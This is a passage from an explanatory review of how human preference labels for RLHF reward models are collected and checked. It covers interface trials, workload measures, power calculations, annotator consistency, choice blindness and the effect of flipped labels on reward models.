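independent observations. Nobody has measured ρ for these pairs, but at 0.5 the 10.4 pairs would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

The experiment supports this concern. Training on all 1,303 steps instead of a sample of 277 raised the human Elo score by 14 points, an expected win rate of 52%. A model trained on 277 pairs, each matching an original with its last version, scored within 22 points of the best model. These differences are well within the margin of error. Almost all of the advantage over plain comparisons came from the kind of pair rather than the number.

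CH-Wang and colleagues infer that one mark per response might be enough, which would save time, but their results don't quite show this. The sampled steps included some from late in a chain, after the model had already fixed earlier spans, so the sample depended on the full set of marks. Only the pairs made from the first step alone needed just one mark, and the model trained on those pairs scored 1525.

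In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for generated images on either people's overall ratings alone or those ratings plus scores for qualities such as brightness and distortion. For the same labelling budget, the overall ratings alone gave better predictions of what people liked. The detailed scores came from a model rather than people, which may have made them less accurate. They did help in a second, artificial test in which the researchers knew exactly which qualities mattered. Asking about parts or qualities is therefore most useful when the developer already knows what makes a response good or bad.

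### Which problems have a location

Factual errors suit part-level feedback well because a false sentence is false wherever it appears, an annotator can check it against a source, and two annotators are likely to agree on it. Many style problems are also local. In the writers' edits, the most common categories were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and cliché (17%).

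An omission leaves no text to highlight, so annotators need a separate way to report it. Kocmi and colleagues added a special tag for missing content, and Wu's workers pointed to the sentence in the source that the response should have used. The TED annotators had no such option and asked for one. When they could choose between marking and correcting a sentence, they tended to mark wrong words and to correct sentences that needed additions or a different word order.

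Structure and overall tone are harder still. A message of condolence can be cold even if no single sentence is, and an explanation can present correct steps in a confusing order. An annotator could highlight the whole text, but that would give no more information than a low score. Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness to a source and warn that their findings may not apply to coherence. Fixing spans one at a time may also damage a response's structure, as happened in the rice chain after its first step.

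For mixed tasks, a tool could let annotators mark errors by severity and flag missing content with a button, then ask them which response is better overall. Kocmi's results support asking for the overall judgement last.

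## Testing an interface before using it

A tool that asks annotators to mark errors, flag omissions and then choose the text they prefer combines steps that nobody has tested together. A developer can compare the new interface with a plain one in a randomised trial before paying for thousands of labels.

### Setting up the trial

The pairs in the trial should resemble the real task, with the same kinds of prompt, the same models and responses of the same length. A trial on short answers about everyday subjects reveals little about a tool meant for page-long answers on medicine. It also helps to plant an error in one response of some pairs. For example, the developer could take a sound answer about leftover rice, make a copy that says the rice is safe to eat after a night on the counter, and count how often annotators choose the original.

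Each pair should appear on both screens, or one screen might get the easier pairs. But no annotator should see the same pair twice, because they may remember their first choice. With ten pairs, four randomly assigned groups can satisfy both conditions:

| Group | First half of the session | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain screen, pairs 1–5 | New screen, pairs 6–10 |
| 2 | New screen, pairs 1–5 | Plain screen, pairs 6–10 |
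| 3 | Plain screen, pairs 6–10 | New screen, pairs 1–5 |
| 4 | New screen, pairs 6–10 | Plain screen, pairs 1–5 |

Practice and tiredness now affect both screens equally, but annotators may carry habits from one screen to the other. Someone who has learned from a list of claims to look for contradictions may keep doing so on the plain screen, which would hide part of the list's benefit. Comparing only the first halves of the sessions avoids this problem but throws away half the data.

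The tool should store the label, the time taken and the annotator's confidence for every comparison. Confidence is most useful when compared with accuracy. If annotators who say they are certain are right 75% of the time on the plain screen and 65% on the new one, the new screen makes people overconfident, even if overall accuracy is unchanged.

The developer should also decide in advance which measure to use to choose between the screens. With five unrelated measures and the usual 5% significance level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a significant difference even if the screens are equally good.

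### Measuring workload

The most common questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which researchers at the American space agency developed in the 1980s to study pilots. After a task, people rate it on six scales from 0 to 100, in steps of 5. An annotator might answer like this:

| Scale | What it covers | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking and perceiving | 75 | 5 |
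| Physical demand | Physical activity | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 60 | 3 |
| Performance | Success at the task (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 65 | 4 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress and discouragement | 50 | 1 |

To set the weights, the person goes through all 15 pairs of scales in a separate step and picks the scale in each pair that matters more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they pick it. The weighted average here is 63. A simpler version, the Raw TLX, skips the weights and takes the plain average, which is 50.

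Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the raw and weighted versions. Some found the raw version more sensitive, some less and some equally sensitive. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, report that the raw version is now recommended (HCI is human-computer interaction). Its drawback for reading tasks is that physical demand counts as much as mental demand. In the example, leaving out physical demand raises the average from 50 to 58. It makes sense to report the six ratings separately as well, which Hart considers useful for finding the source of a problem. For example, a list of claims might reduce mental demand but increase time pressure.

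The questionnaire can also miss large differences. Babaei and colleagues had people type with a single key while a highlight moved across groups of letters. One group had one second to react to each step, and the other had half a second. The half-second group needed about twice as many steps per letter, but rated their workload at 48 on average, compared with 52 in the one-second group. With 98 people, the difference in workload ratings was not statistically significant.

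Each person in that experiment tried only one speed, so they had nothing to compare their task with. People who use both screens can compare them, like those who saw both of Hsee's dictionaries, and may give more informative ratings. Hart warns, however, that one task can affect the rating of the next, which is another reason to balance the order of the screens.

A lower workload isn't necessarily an improvement, because annotators can reduce their workload by reading less. Hart also notes that doing well at a difficult task may require a lot of effort. Workload ratings can help a developer choose between screens that produce equally good labels, or show that a screen that produces better labels is too tiring to use all day.

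### How many labels the trial needs

A trial that is too small will probably miss a real improvement. The chance of detecting an improvement of a given size is called the trial's power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If accuracy is p₁ on the plain screen and p₂ on the new one, the number of labels needed per screen is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For the accuracies in the DxHF trial, 61.6% and 66.3%, this gives

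n = 7.85 × 0.460 / 0.00221 ≈ 1,630

The developer therefore needs about 3,260 labels. Shi and colleagues paid participants £6 for a session of ten comparisons, and at that rate the labels would cost about £2,000. Collecting them would take 380 hours if every comparison took seven minutes, the time measured for long answers.

Smaller gains take far more labels to detect. Detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 345 labels per screen, while a gain of 2 points takes about 9,200. With 800 labels per screen, as in the DxHF trial, the power to detect a true gain of 4.7 points is about 50%. Significant results from a trial that small also tend to overstate the gain, because an observed gain has to reach roughly 4.7 points to be significant. If the true gain were 3 points, every significant gain would be an overestimate.

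Some aids, such as highlights, are meant to save time without making the labels worse. To test such an aid, the developer has to choose the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and rule out anything bigger. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a small trial would often find none even if the aid did harm. If accuracy is really 61.6% on the screens with and without the aid, ruling out a loss of more than 2 percentage points takes about 7,300 labels per screen.

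#### Using the same people for both screens

The formula assumes that labels are independent, but labels from the same person are correlated because careful people get more comparisons right than careless ones. The correlation might be 0.05, and each person might make ten comparisons.

If each person uses only one screen, the required number of labels is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, giving about 2,370 per screen and requiring about 470 people. If everyone makes five comparisons on each screen, the differences between people cancel out. The required number is then multiplied by 1 − 0.05, or 0.95, giving about 1,550 labels per screen and requiring about 310 people. The reduction is smaller if the new screen helps some people much more than others.

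#### Using the same pairs many times

Reusing a few pairs raises the number of labels needed, because a new screen will help more on some pairs than on others. If the gain has a standard deviation of 15 points between pairs, the average over ten pairs has a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, from the choice of pairs alone. That is as large as the gain the developer hopes to detect, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce it. The full variance of the estimated gain is

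0.15² / (number of pairs) + 0.460 / (labels per screen)

For 80% power, this has to be no more than 0.00028. The table shows what that requires.

| Different pairs | Labels needed per screen | Labels per pair on each screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough | |
| 100 | 8,150 | 82 |
| 200 | 2,720 | 14 |
| 500 | 1,950 | 4 |
| 1,710 | 1,710 | 1 |

The 15-point figure is a guess, and a pilot would give a better estimate. Still, new pairs of responses are easy to produce, so a trial should use hundreds of them and collect a few labels on each, as Kern's study of layouts did with tweets.

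The analysis has to check whether the gain holds across both people and pairs. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for checking only whether their results held across people, when they also wanted to generalise to words they hadn't tested. A simple solution is to calculate the gain for each person and test whether the average differs from zero, then do the same for each pair. The second test is hard to pass with few pairs. If a new screen does better on seven pairs out of ten, a split at least that uneven would occur 34% of the time by chance. The screen would have to do better on at least nine for the result to be significant.

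A mixed-effects model, a type of regression, handles both at once:

log-odds of a correct label = baseline + screen + person + pair + (person × screen) + (pair × screen)

The last two terms let the screen's effect vary between people and between pairs. Without the last one, the model treats fifty labels on one pair as though they came from fifty different pairs, and the result looks more certain than it is.

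### What counts as a better label

These calculations depend on knowing which label is correct. For most pairs nobody knows, so developers instead check whether the labels match existing ones, whether annotators agree with each other, or whether people give the same label when they see the pair again. All three measures can improve while the labels become less accurate.

Imagine a new screen that puts a "more detailed" badge on the longer response. On the plain screen, annotators pick the better response 65% of the time. On the new screen, they pick the badged response 80% of the time, whatever it contains, and the longer response is the better one in 55% of pairs. The reference labels come from earlier annotators who chose the longer response 70% of the time. If people otherwise choose independently, the results look like this:

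| Measure | Plain screen | Screen with the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator picks the better response | 65% | 53% |
| Two annotators agree | 54.5% | 68% |
| One annotator repeats their own choice | 54.5% | 68% |
| Label matches the reference label | 51% | 62% |

All three measures that a developer can easily calculate favour the badge because the annotators now respond to the same cue, even though the badge has made their labels little better than random. Subtler cues in real tools, such as bold keywords, a relevance score or a model's critique, can also give annotators a shared reason to choose, and agreement figures don't measure whether that reason is a good one.

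The quality of reference labels depends on how they were produced. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a 2024 audit of the HH-RLHF dataset, found quality problems in the data and failures in how its concepts were defined.

Experts are harder to mislead if they see the plain texts, have sources to consult and take as long as they need. Using them is also affordable for a trial, since checking both responses in 500 pairs at 4 dollars per response would cost about 4,000 dollars, less than 1% of a small data contract. But checking facts doesn't show which tone is better, and experts disagree too. The planted errors are a cheaper check because the developer already knows the right answer, but they test only whether annotators notice errors of that kind.

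Judging an interface by the quality of the model trained on its labels comes closest to measuring what the developer cares about. It is also the most expensive standard. The developer has to train a model on each set of labels, preferably several times because training runs vary, and then compare the models. If one model's true win rate is 55%, it takes about 780 judgements to show that the two aren't equally good. If it is 52%, it takes about 4,900.

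Those judgements also have to be collected through an interface, and using the new one could unfairly favour the model trained on its labels. Matching formats seemed to have this effect in Bansal's study. In the badge example, a model trained on the new labels would learn to write longer answers, and judges who saw the badge would prefer them. Checking the facts in both models' answers would avoid this bias.

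Developers can test a tool meant to catch errors most reliably by measuring how accurately raters judge fact-checked pairs and find planted errors, using agreement between raters only as a diagnostic. If agreement rises but accuracy doesn't, the developer should look for a cue that all the raters are following.

### Whose judgement the labels represent

Matters of taste may have no correct label to compare answers with. Whether the interface may influence annotators then depends on why the developer is asking them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, who can extend the designers' own judgements, supply evidence, or exercise authority over how the system behaves. He applies this distinction to how developers choose, instruct and check annotators and combine their labels, but it also has consequences for the interface.

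If annotators extend the designers' judgement, their job is to label as the designers would if the designers had time to label everything. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, because its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. On this view, steering annotators is acceptable as long as it leads them to the choice the designers would have made, and teaching them a rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did in their driving games, is good training. The natural test is how well the annotators' labels match the designers' own.

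The evidence account covers two different cases. In one, annotators give evidence about a fact, such as whether the dose of a medicine is right. The screen may influence them in any way that makes them right more often, for example by showing a passage from a reliable source. But it shouldn't lead them all to make the same mistakes, because a majority vote can't correct those.

Annotators may instead be giving evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether people find certain song lyrics offensive. The labels then work like a poll, and a 60–40 split is a finding rather than an error. Coyne advises against judging such labels by how often annotators agree or whether they match the designers' answers. An interface that turns the 60–40 split into 90–10 makes the labels look more consistent but misrepresents what the community thinks.

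On the authority account, the annotators' decision gives developers a reason to act on it even if the developers disagree. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature" and suggests using one to decide, for example, whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. He thinks annotators could have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers agree to be guided by them. Steering annotators towards the developers' preferred answer would destroy the independence that makes their decision legitimate. Giving them neutral background information seems compatible with that independence, just as a jury hears evidence before it decides.

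Few existing tools meet those conditions. Arena's voters are self-selected, and Anthropic selected its annotators by the quality of their writing. Yet a researcher at CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, writes in the essay *Are Preferences the Currency of Democracy?* (2025) that learning from human preferences feels like "an intensely democratic process".

Developers also mix the roles. Coyne thinks Anthropic's 2022 project was meant to gather independent evidence, because annotators could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves. But Anthropic also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which he thinks diluted the annotators' judgement with the designers'. InstructGPT's annotators had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without clear guidance on whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain why annotators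 often disagree. Nobody has tested this, but a developer could start by asking annotators after a trial whether they had applied their own standard, the company's or the public's.

Coyne would separate the qualities and treat each one according to its role. In the rice comparison, annotators would give evidence about whether the advice is safe, with a source on the screen. They would judge tone by the company's style guide, and the developer would check their tone labels against its own. This fits the tools that ask about several qualities, but someone must still decide how much a friendly tone counts against a missing warning. Coyne accepts that his proposal leaves this open, and points out that a single overall preference also contains a hidden weighting of this kind.

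#### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can't tell which role the annotators had, or whether the interface steered them, unless the developer publishes how it collected the labels. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is both survey research, because it collects, filters and combines people's judgements, and content moderation, because the result determines what a model may produce.

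They find that current RLHF projects fall short of established standards for surveys. One weakness is construct validity, which is whether a question measures what it is supposed to. The badge example lacks it because the developer asks about quality and gets answers about length. Another weakness is how projects define the population, the people whose views the labels are supposed to represent. A trial of two screens can expose a failure of construct validity, but it can't fix a badly chosen group of annotators, who may give the same unrepresentative answers on both.

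Viewed as content moderation, RLHF has rules that are hard to find. People can read and dispute a website's moderation policy, but the rules in RLHF are partly in the instructions to annotators and partly in how the developer resolves disagreements, and they end up inside the model. D'Alonzo and colleagues base this on OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents since 2017, which are good evidence of what one company discloses, but not of what it does internally or of how other companies behave.

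They call for much greater transparency, and their analysis focuses on how developers select and instruct annotators. Survey researchers Eckman, Kern and colleagues (2024) suggest more specific items in a talk, *The Science of Data Collection*. They list screenshots of the labelling tool, the order in which annotators saw the items, the training materials and the annotators' characteristics. A developer who has run a trial already has all of these, so publishing them would take little extra work. The screenshots alone would show readers if the tool had put a badge on the longer response.

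## Checking labels during collection

A trial tests a tool for about an hour per person, but collecting a full dataset can take months. In that time, new annotators join, experienced ones speed up, and a software update may break the page without anyone noticing. Most pairs get only one label, so there is no second label to compare it with. Developers therefore build checks into the labelling process.

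| Check | What the developer does | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Shows an annotator the same pair again later | Random or unstable answers | Mistakes the annotator makes both times |
| Swapped order | Repeats a pair with the responses in each other's place | Choices that depend on position | Other habits, such as favouring length |
| Reworded equivalents | Asks the same thing in different words | Answers that depend on the wording | Habits that survive rewording |
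| Items with known answers | Mixes in pairs with one clearly better response | Inattention and misunderstood instructions | Unstable answers on close pairs |
| Time limits | Flags labels that arrive too quickly | Labels given without reading | Slow labels given without reading |
| Written reasons | Asks why the annotator chose a response | Choices based on a misreading | Reasons made up afterwards |

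Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't simply remember their first answer. They want 15 to 20 repeats per person, which at a 5% rate requires each annotator to label 300 to 400 items. If long responses take seven minutes to compare, 400 comparisons take about 47 hours.

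Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. If an annotator's true repeat rate is 68%, chance alone could put their result anywhere from about 48% to 88%. But 20 repeats from each of 50 annotators would measure the average rate to within about 3 points. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots, showed every participant the same 20 scenarios twice and gave less weight to people whose answers changed more. Each scenario produced several answers because it asked about several possible actions. With only one choice per pair, differences in weight between annotators would be partly due to chance.

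A low repeat rate can also look worse than it is. If an annotator picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, they make the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8 this comes to 68%, the rate that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found after three days. About a third of the choices changed, but by this formula the annotators went against their usual preference only a fifth of the time. (The formula ignores ties, which that study allowed.)

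Items with known answers, or golden questions, give a quicker result. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes them for monitoring preference annotators. They mainly catch people who aren't paying attention, since a pair needs a clear winner to have a known answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, used such a question to filter its labels, then split the remaining data into random halves. The overall preferences in the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. This is good evidence that the averages are reliable, but averages can be stable even if many individual labels would change on another day.

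Time limits have to allow for the length of the text. The trained annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. Reading two 300-word responses takes over two minutes at the essay examiners' pace, so a label submitted after only 20 seconds is worth checking. A maximum time is riskier than a minimum because it pushes slow, careful readers towards satisficing.

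Rewording responses is harder to use in preference labelling, because a reworded response may be better or worse than the original. Rewording the question is safer. Ghafouri and colleagues consider "Is this response helpful?" equivalent to asking whether the response assists the user effectively. But changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" would add a second standard.

None of these checks reliably catches annotators who understand the question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can still label consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing some annotators about how they interpret the question.

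### When the same person gives different answers

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when interviewers repeated political questions months later, many people's answers had little connection with their earlier ones. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data contains non-attitudes too, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine labels.

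Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the models' replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

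The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of error. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. For example, asking what personal details a school records about its pupils is more intrusive than asking how it records grades. The paper's appendix implies that in about 106 of the 240 gaps, or more than 40%, annotators correctly rated the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher.

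The PRISM figure is also uncertain because the appendix gives a larger count at the same similarity threshold, with 24,138 of 43,933 pairs inconsistent (55%). PRISM participants rated up to four replies to each opening prompt, so the larger count may include different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to rate differently.

The three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words are a better test. In 47 of 281 cases (17%), the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between these two versions, so the wording shifted ratings in one direction. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, the average hardly changed, but 22% of people changed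 their rating by more than 30 points. Averaging over many people would remove the inconsistency in the software pair but not the shift in the reactor pair.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories, each of which calls for a different response from the developer.

| Category | What it means | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude it or give it less weight |
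| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference from whatever stands out at that moment | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the text or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, which may still be unsettled | Use it for training |

The researchers applied these categories to 44 cases from PRISM in which an annotator had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The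 researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. They counted 25 non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference.

The 57% is a share of cases already selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean most preference data is meaningless. The 25 non-attitudes are less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs the team started with. Ghafouri and colleagues say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

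The categories also rest on the researchers' guesses about what annotators were thinking. The researchers sorted the cases partly by type of content, and all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, ended up as non-attitudes. The paper treats this result as some support for the categories, which is partly circular.

The PRISM screen may explain some of the inconsistency. The slider showed no number, so participants couldn't deliberately repeat an earlier score. They also rated several replies together, and the same greeting may look better beside a rude one than beside a warmer one. After the first message, both replies came from the same model, so two identical greetings could have appeared on one screen. Kirk and colleagues accept that rating on a scale makes each person's answers somewhat noisier.

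These were ratings of single items, and a changed rating doesn't necessarily mean a changed preference. Someone who rates the greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may prefer it to an insult on both days. The results therefore can't show how often an annotator would reverse a pairwise comparison.

### How removing annotators changes the majority

Removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed the majority harm label for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11.3%). Ghafouri and colleagues measured this by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and recording whether most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed the label for 11 prompts. They report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the label for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure seems to be the sum of the two results, 28 out of 150.

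Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, so some labels would change whichever annotators they removed. If 53 out of 100 people rate a prompt above 50, a random half of the 100 will have the opposite majority about one time in five. The experiment needed a control that removed annotators at random.

It also defined inconsistency unusually, without repeated items. The team grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking can look less consistent than someone who gives both 85, even though the first person may be reading more carefully.

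The more consistent half of raters rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm labels more lenient. Alternatively, the consistency measure may give higher scores to people who treat everything on a sensitive theme as harmful. If so, removing the less consistent half would make the dataset stricter without making it more accurate.

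### Objections to the argument

One objection is that better statistical models can handle inconsistent labels. If someone chooses A in three comparisons out of four, a reward model can treat this as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this approach often makes sense for constructed preferences, but argue that it also treats non-attitudes as weak preferences. For pairwise comparisons, this worry seems exaggerated. If annotators have no preference between two greetings and choose at random, the Bradley-Terry model learns to score them equally, which is reasonable. The danger is greater when people without a preference all follow the same cue, such as length.

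Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some inconsistencies push labels in one direction, in response to the possible objection that errors average out in a large dataset and that existing training methods work well enough. The reactor prompts are better evidence for this than the harm labels. The researchers concede that nobody knows how common such effects are, or whether filtering by consistency improves the trained model.

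A simpler explanation for the inconsistency is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistency also occurs among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content. But attention can also vary with the content, since few people concentrate on a routine greeting. A developer deciding whether to keep a label often doesn't need to know whether the annotator had no preference or didn't read the text.

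Checking labels need not be expensive. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the labels in a 10,000-label project adds 250 dollars to a 5,000-dollar budget. They accept that human preference data may become less important, but point out that developers still use it for safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

### Choice blindness

A written reason may not show whether a preference is real or a guess. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

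Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people object when a labelling interface shows them the wrong response as their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short responses (50 to 500 characters) from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. In 91% of these 200 trials, the participant didn't say that anything was wrong.

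In one example, a participant chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Models sorted the written reasons according to the response they matched, and Wu checked the results:

| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 trials |
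|---|---|
| Said that this was not their choice | 9.0% |
| Gave a reason that fitted their original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Gave a reason too vague to match either | 35.5% |

Wu's experiment doesn't quite show that annotators construct their preferences while answering, as Wu concludes, because participants never had to choose again. Someone can have a stable preference for one answer and still not remember its wording once it is off the screen. The 34.5% whose reasons fitted their original choice apparently remembered what they had liked, and may not have reread the page. The 21% who defended the swapped response come closest to having changed their minds, but they may also have trusted the page and looked for something good in the text shown.

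Some participants may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed they had clicked the wrong button or that the website was faulty. Many HH-RLHF pairs are also close in quality, which gives people less reason to object.

An experiment could separate memory from preference by keeping both responses on screen in half the trials and asking everyone to choose again a few days later. If people noticed the swaps when both texts were visible and repeated their choices later, the problem would be memory. People are likely to remember long responses less well than they remembered the ones here. Wu notes that professional tools often keep both responses on screen, so fewer of their users may miss a swap.

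Choice blindness matters for preference labels when a tool stores the wrong choice because of a misclick or a software bug, since a page asking annotators to confirm or explain that choice may not reveal the mistake. The page could even lead annotators to prefer the wrong choice, as in experiments Wu cites where people later preferred the face they had been tricked into defending. Choice blindness doesn't by itself make labels wrong, because Wu's participants made their choices before the swap and an ordinary tool would have stored them correctly.

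### Making written reasons more useful

A convincing reason is weak evidence that the annotator chose on that basis. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by differences in quality, and none mentioned position. In Wu's study, the reasons people gave in unnoticed swaps were about as long as their ordinary reasons and took about as long to write, so neither length nor writing time would have distinguished them.

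Reasons are still useful if someone can check them against the text. The annotators for *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) had to quote the passage that justified their verdict. In the leftover rice example, quoting response B's sentence about the counter would show a reviewer exactly what the annotator objected to, whereas "A is more accurate" would not. A tool should ask for the quotation while both responses are visible. Even then, the quotation shows only that the passage supports the verdict, because the annotator may have chosen the verdict first and looked for a passage afterwards.

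### What happens when labels are wrong

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. The experiment took the roughly 161,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of them at random, and trained reward models on the result. The test set kept its original labels. For the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, accuracy fell as follows:

| Training labels flipped | Fall in accuracy |
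|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The first losses are small partly because random errors shrink the score gaps without reversing them. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B and the developer flips 30% of the labels, 59% of the labels still favor A. Accuracy misses most of the damage because it only measures which response gets the higher score. In Wu's experiment, the small model's average score gap fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model with 2 billion parameters, it fell by half at about 33%.

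Other work also suggests that accuracy is a poor way to detect bad labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that flipped labels pulled reward models' predictions towards 50% long before they reduced accuracy much. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's RewardBench score only from 0.843 to 0.804.

Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The picks of the model trained with half the labels flipped scored no better than random responses under the model trained on the original labels. But its own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of responses increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the method was working.

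The damage to a trained language model may also grow faster as the error rate rises. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained small models with DPO on simulated labels. Below an error rate of 30%, raising the error rate by 10 points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points.

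#### Errors on close pairs

In another test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the largest score gaps left the reward model largely intact, while flipping those with the smallest nearly destroyed its ability to tell good responses from bad. Wu sees this as a serious problem, because people are probably least certain about close pairs.

The result is surprising because flipping every label on a pair that people split 52 to 48 only makes the split 48 to 52, which should hardly matter, while flipping a 95–5 split should do far more harm. Wu doesn't explain how the experiment measured closeness, so it is hard to tell why the opposite happened. The experiment also flipped every label on the closest pairs, whereas an annotator who couldn't decide would get about half of them right.

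Gao and colleagues simulated a more realistic annotator, who makes more mistakes when the two texts are closer in quality. At the same overall error rate, these mistakes did about as much harm as random ones. The claim that errors on close pairs are the most damaging therefore needs to be confirmed by another experiment.

### Which pairs to label twice

Labelling new pairs usually helps a reward model more than relabelling old ones, so a developer should choose repeats carefully. Repeating a random 5% of pairs is a sensible start, because only a random sample shows how consistent the labels are overall. The same annotator should label these pairs again, preferably days later and with the order of the responses swapped in half of them.

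The best labels to recheck are those that a reward model trained on the other labels confidently contradicts. *RLTHF* reports that reversing such labels automatically improved results on both summaries and HH-RLHF. Sending them to a second person is safer, because the reward model may just score the longer response higher. Labels submitted too quickly are also worth sending to a second person, who may find a clear mistake after reading both texts.

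Pairs marked "slightly better" are the next to check. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 74% of their strong preferences after three days but only 59% of their slight ones. With 75 repeats in all, that difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. Wu's result is another, weaker reason to check these pairs. They are also worth having in the dataset. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with small predicted gaps were the best use of a limited budget, although it used simulated annotators and ignored the extra time that close pairs may take people.

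A developer can have the same person label a pair again to check whether the preference is stable, or have a different person label it to check whether others share the preference. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, so a second person's disagreement doesn't prove that the first was wrong. If neither made a factual mistake, the developer can train on the pair as a tie. Deleting every such pair would leave a dataset of easy choices. For a test set, a third person's label is worth paying for.

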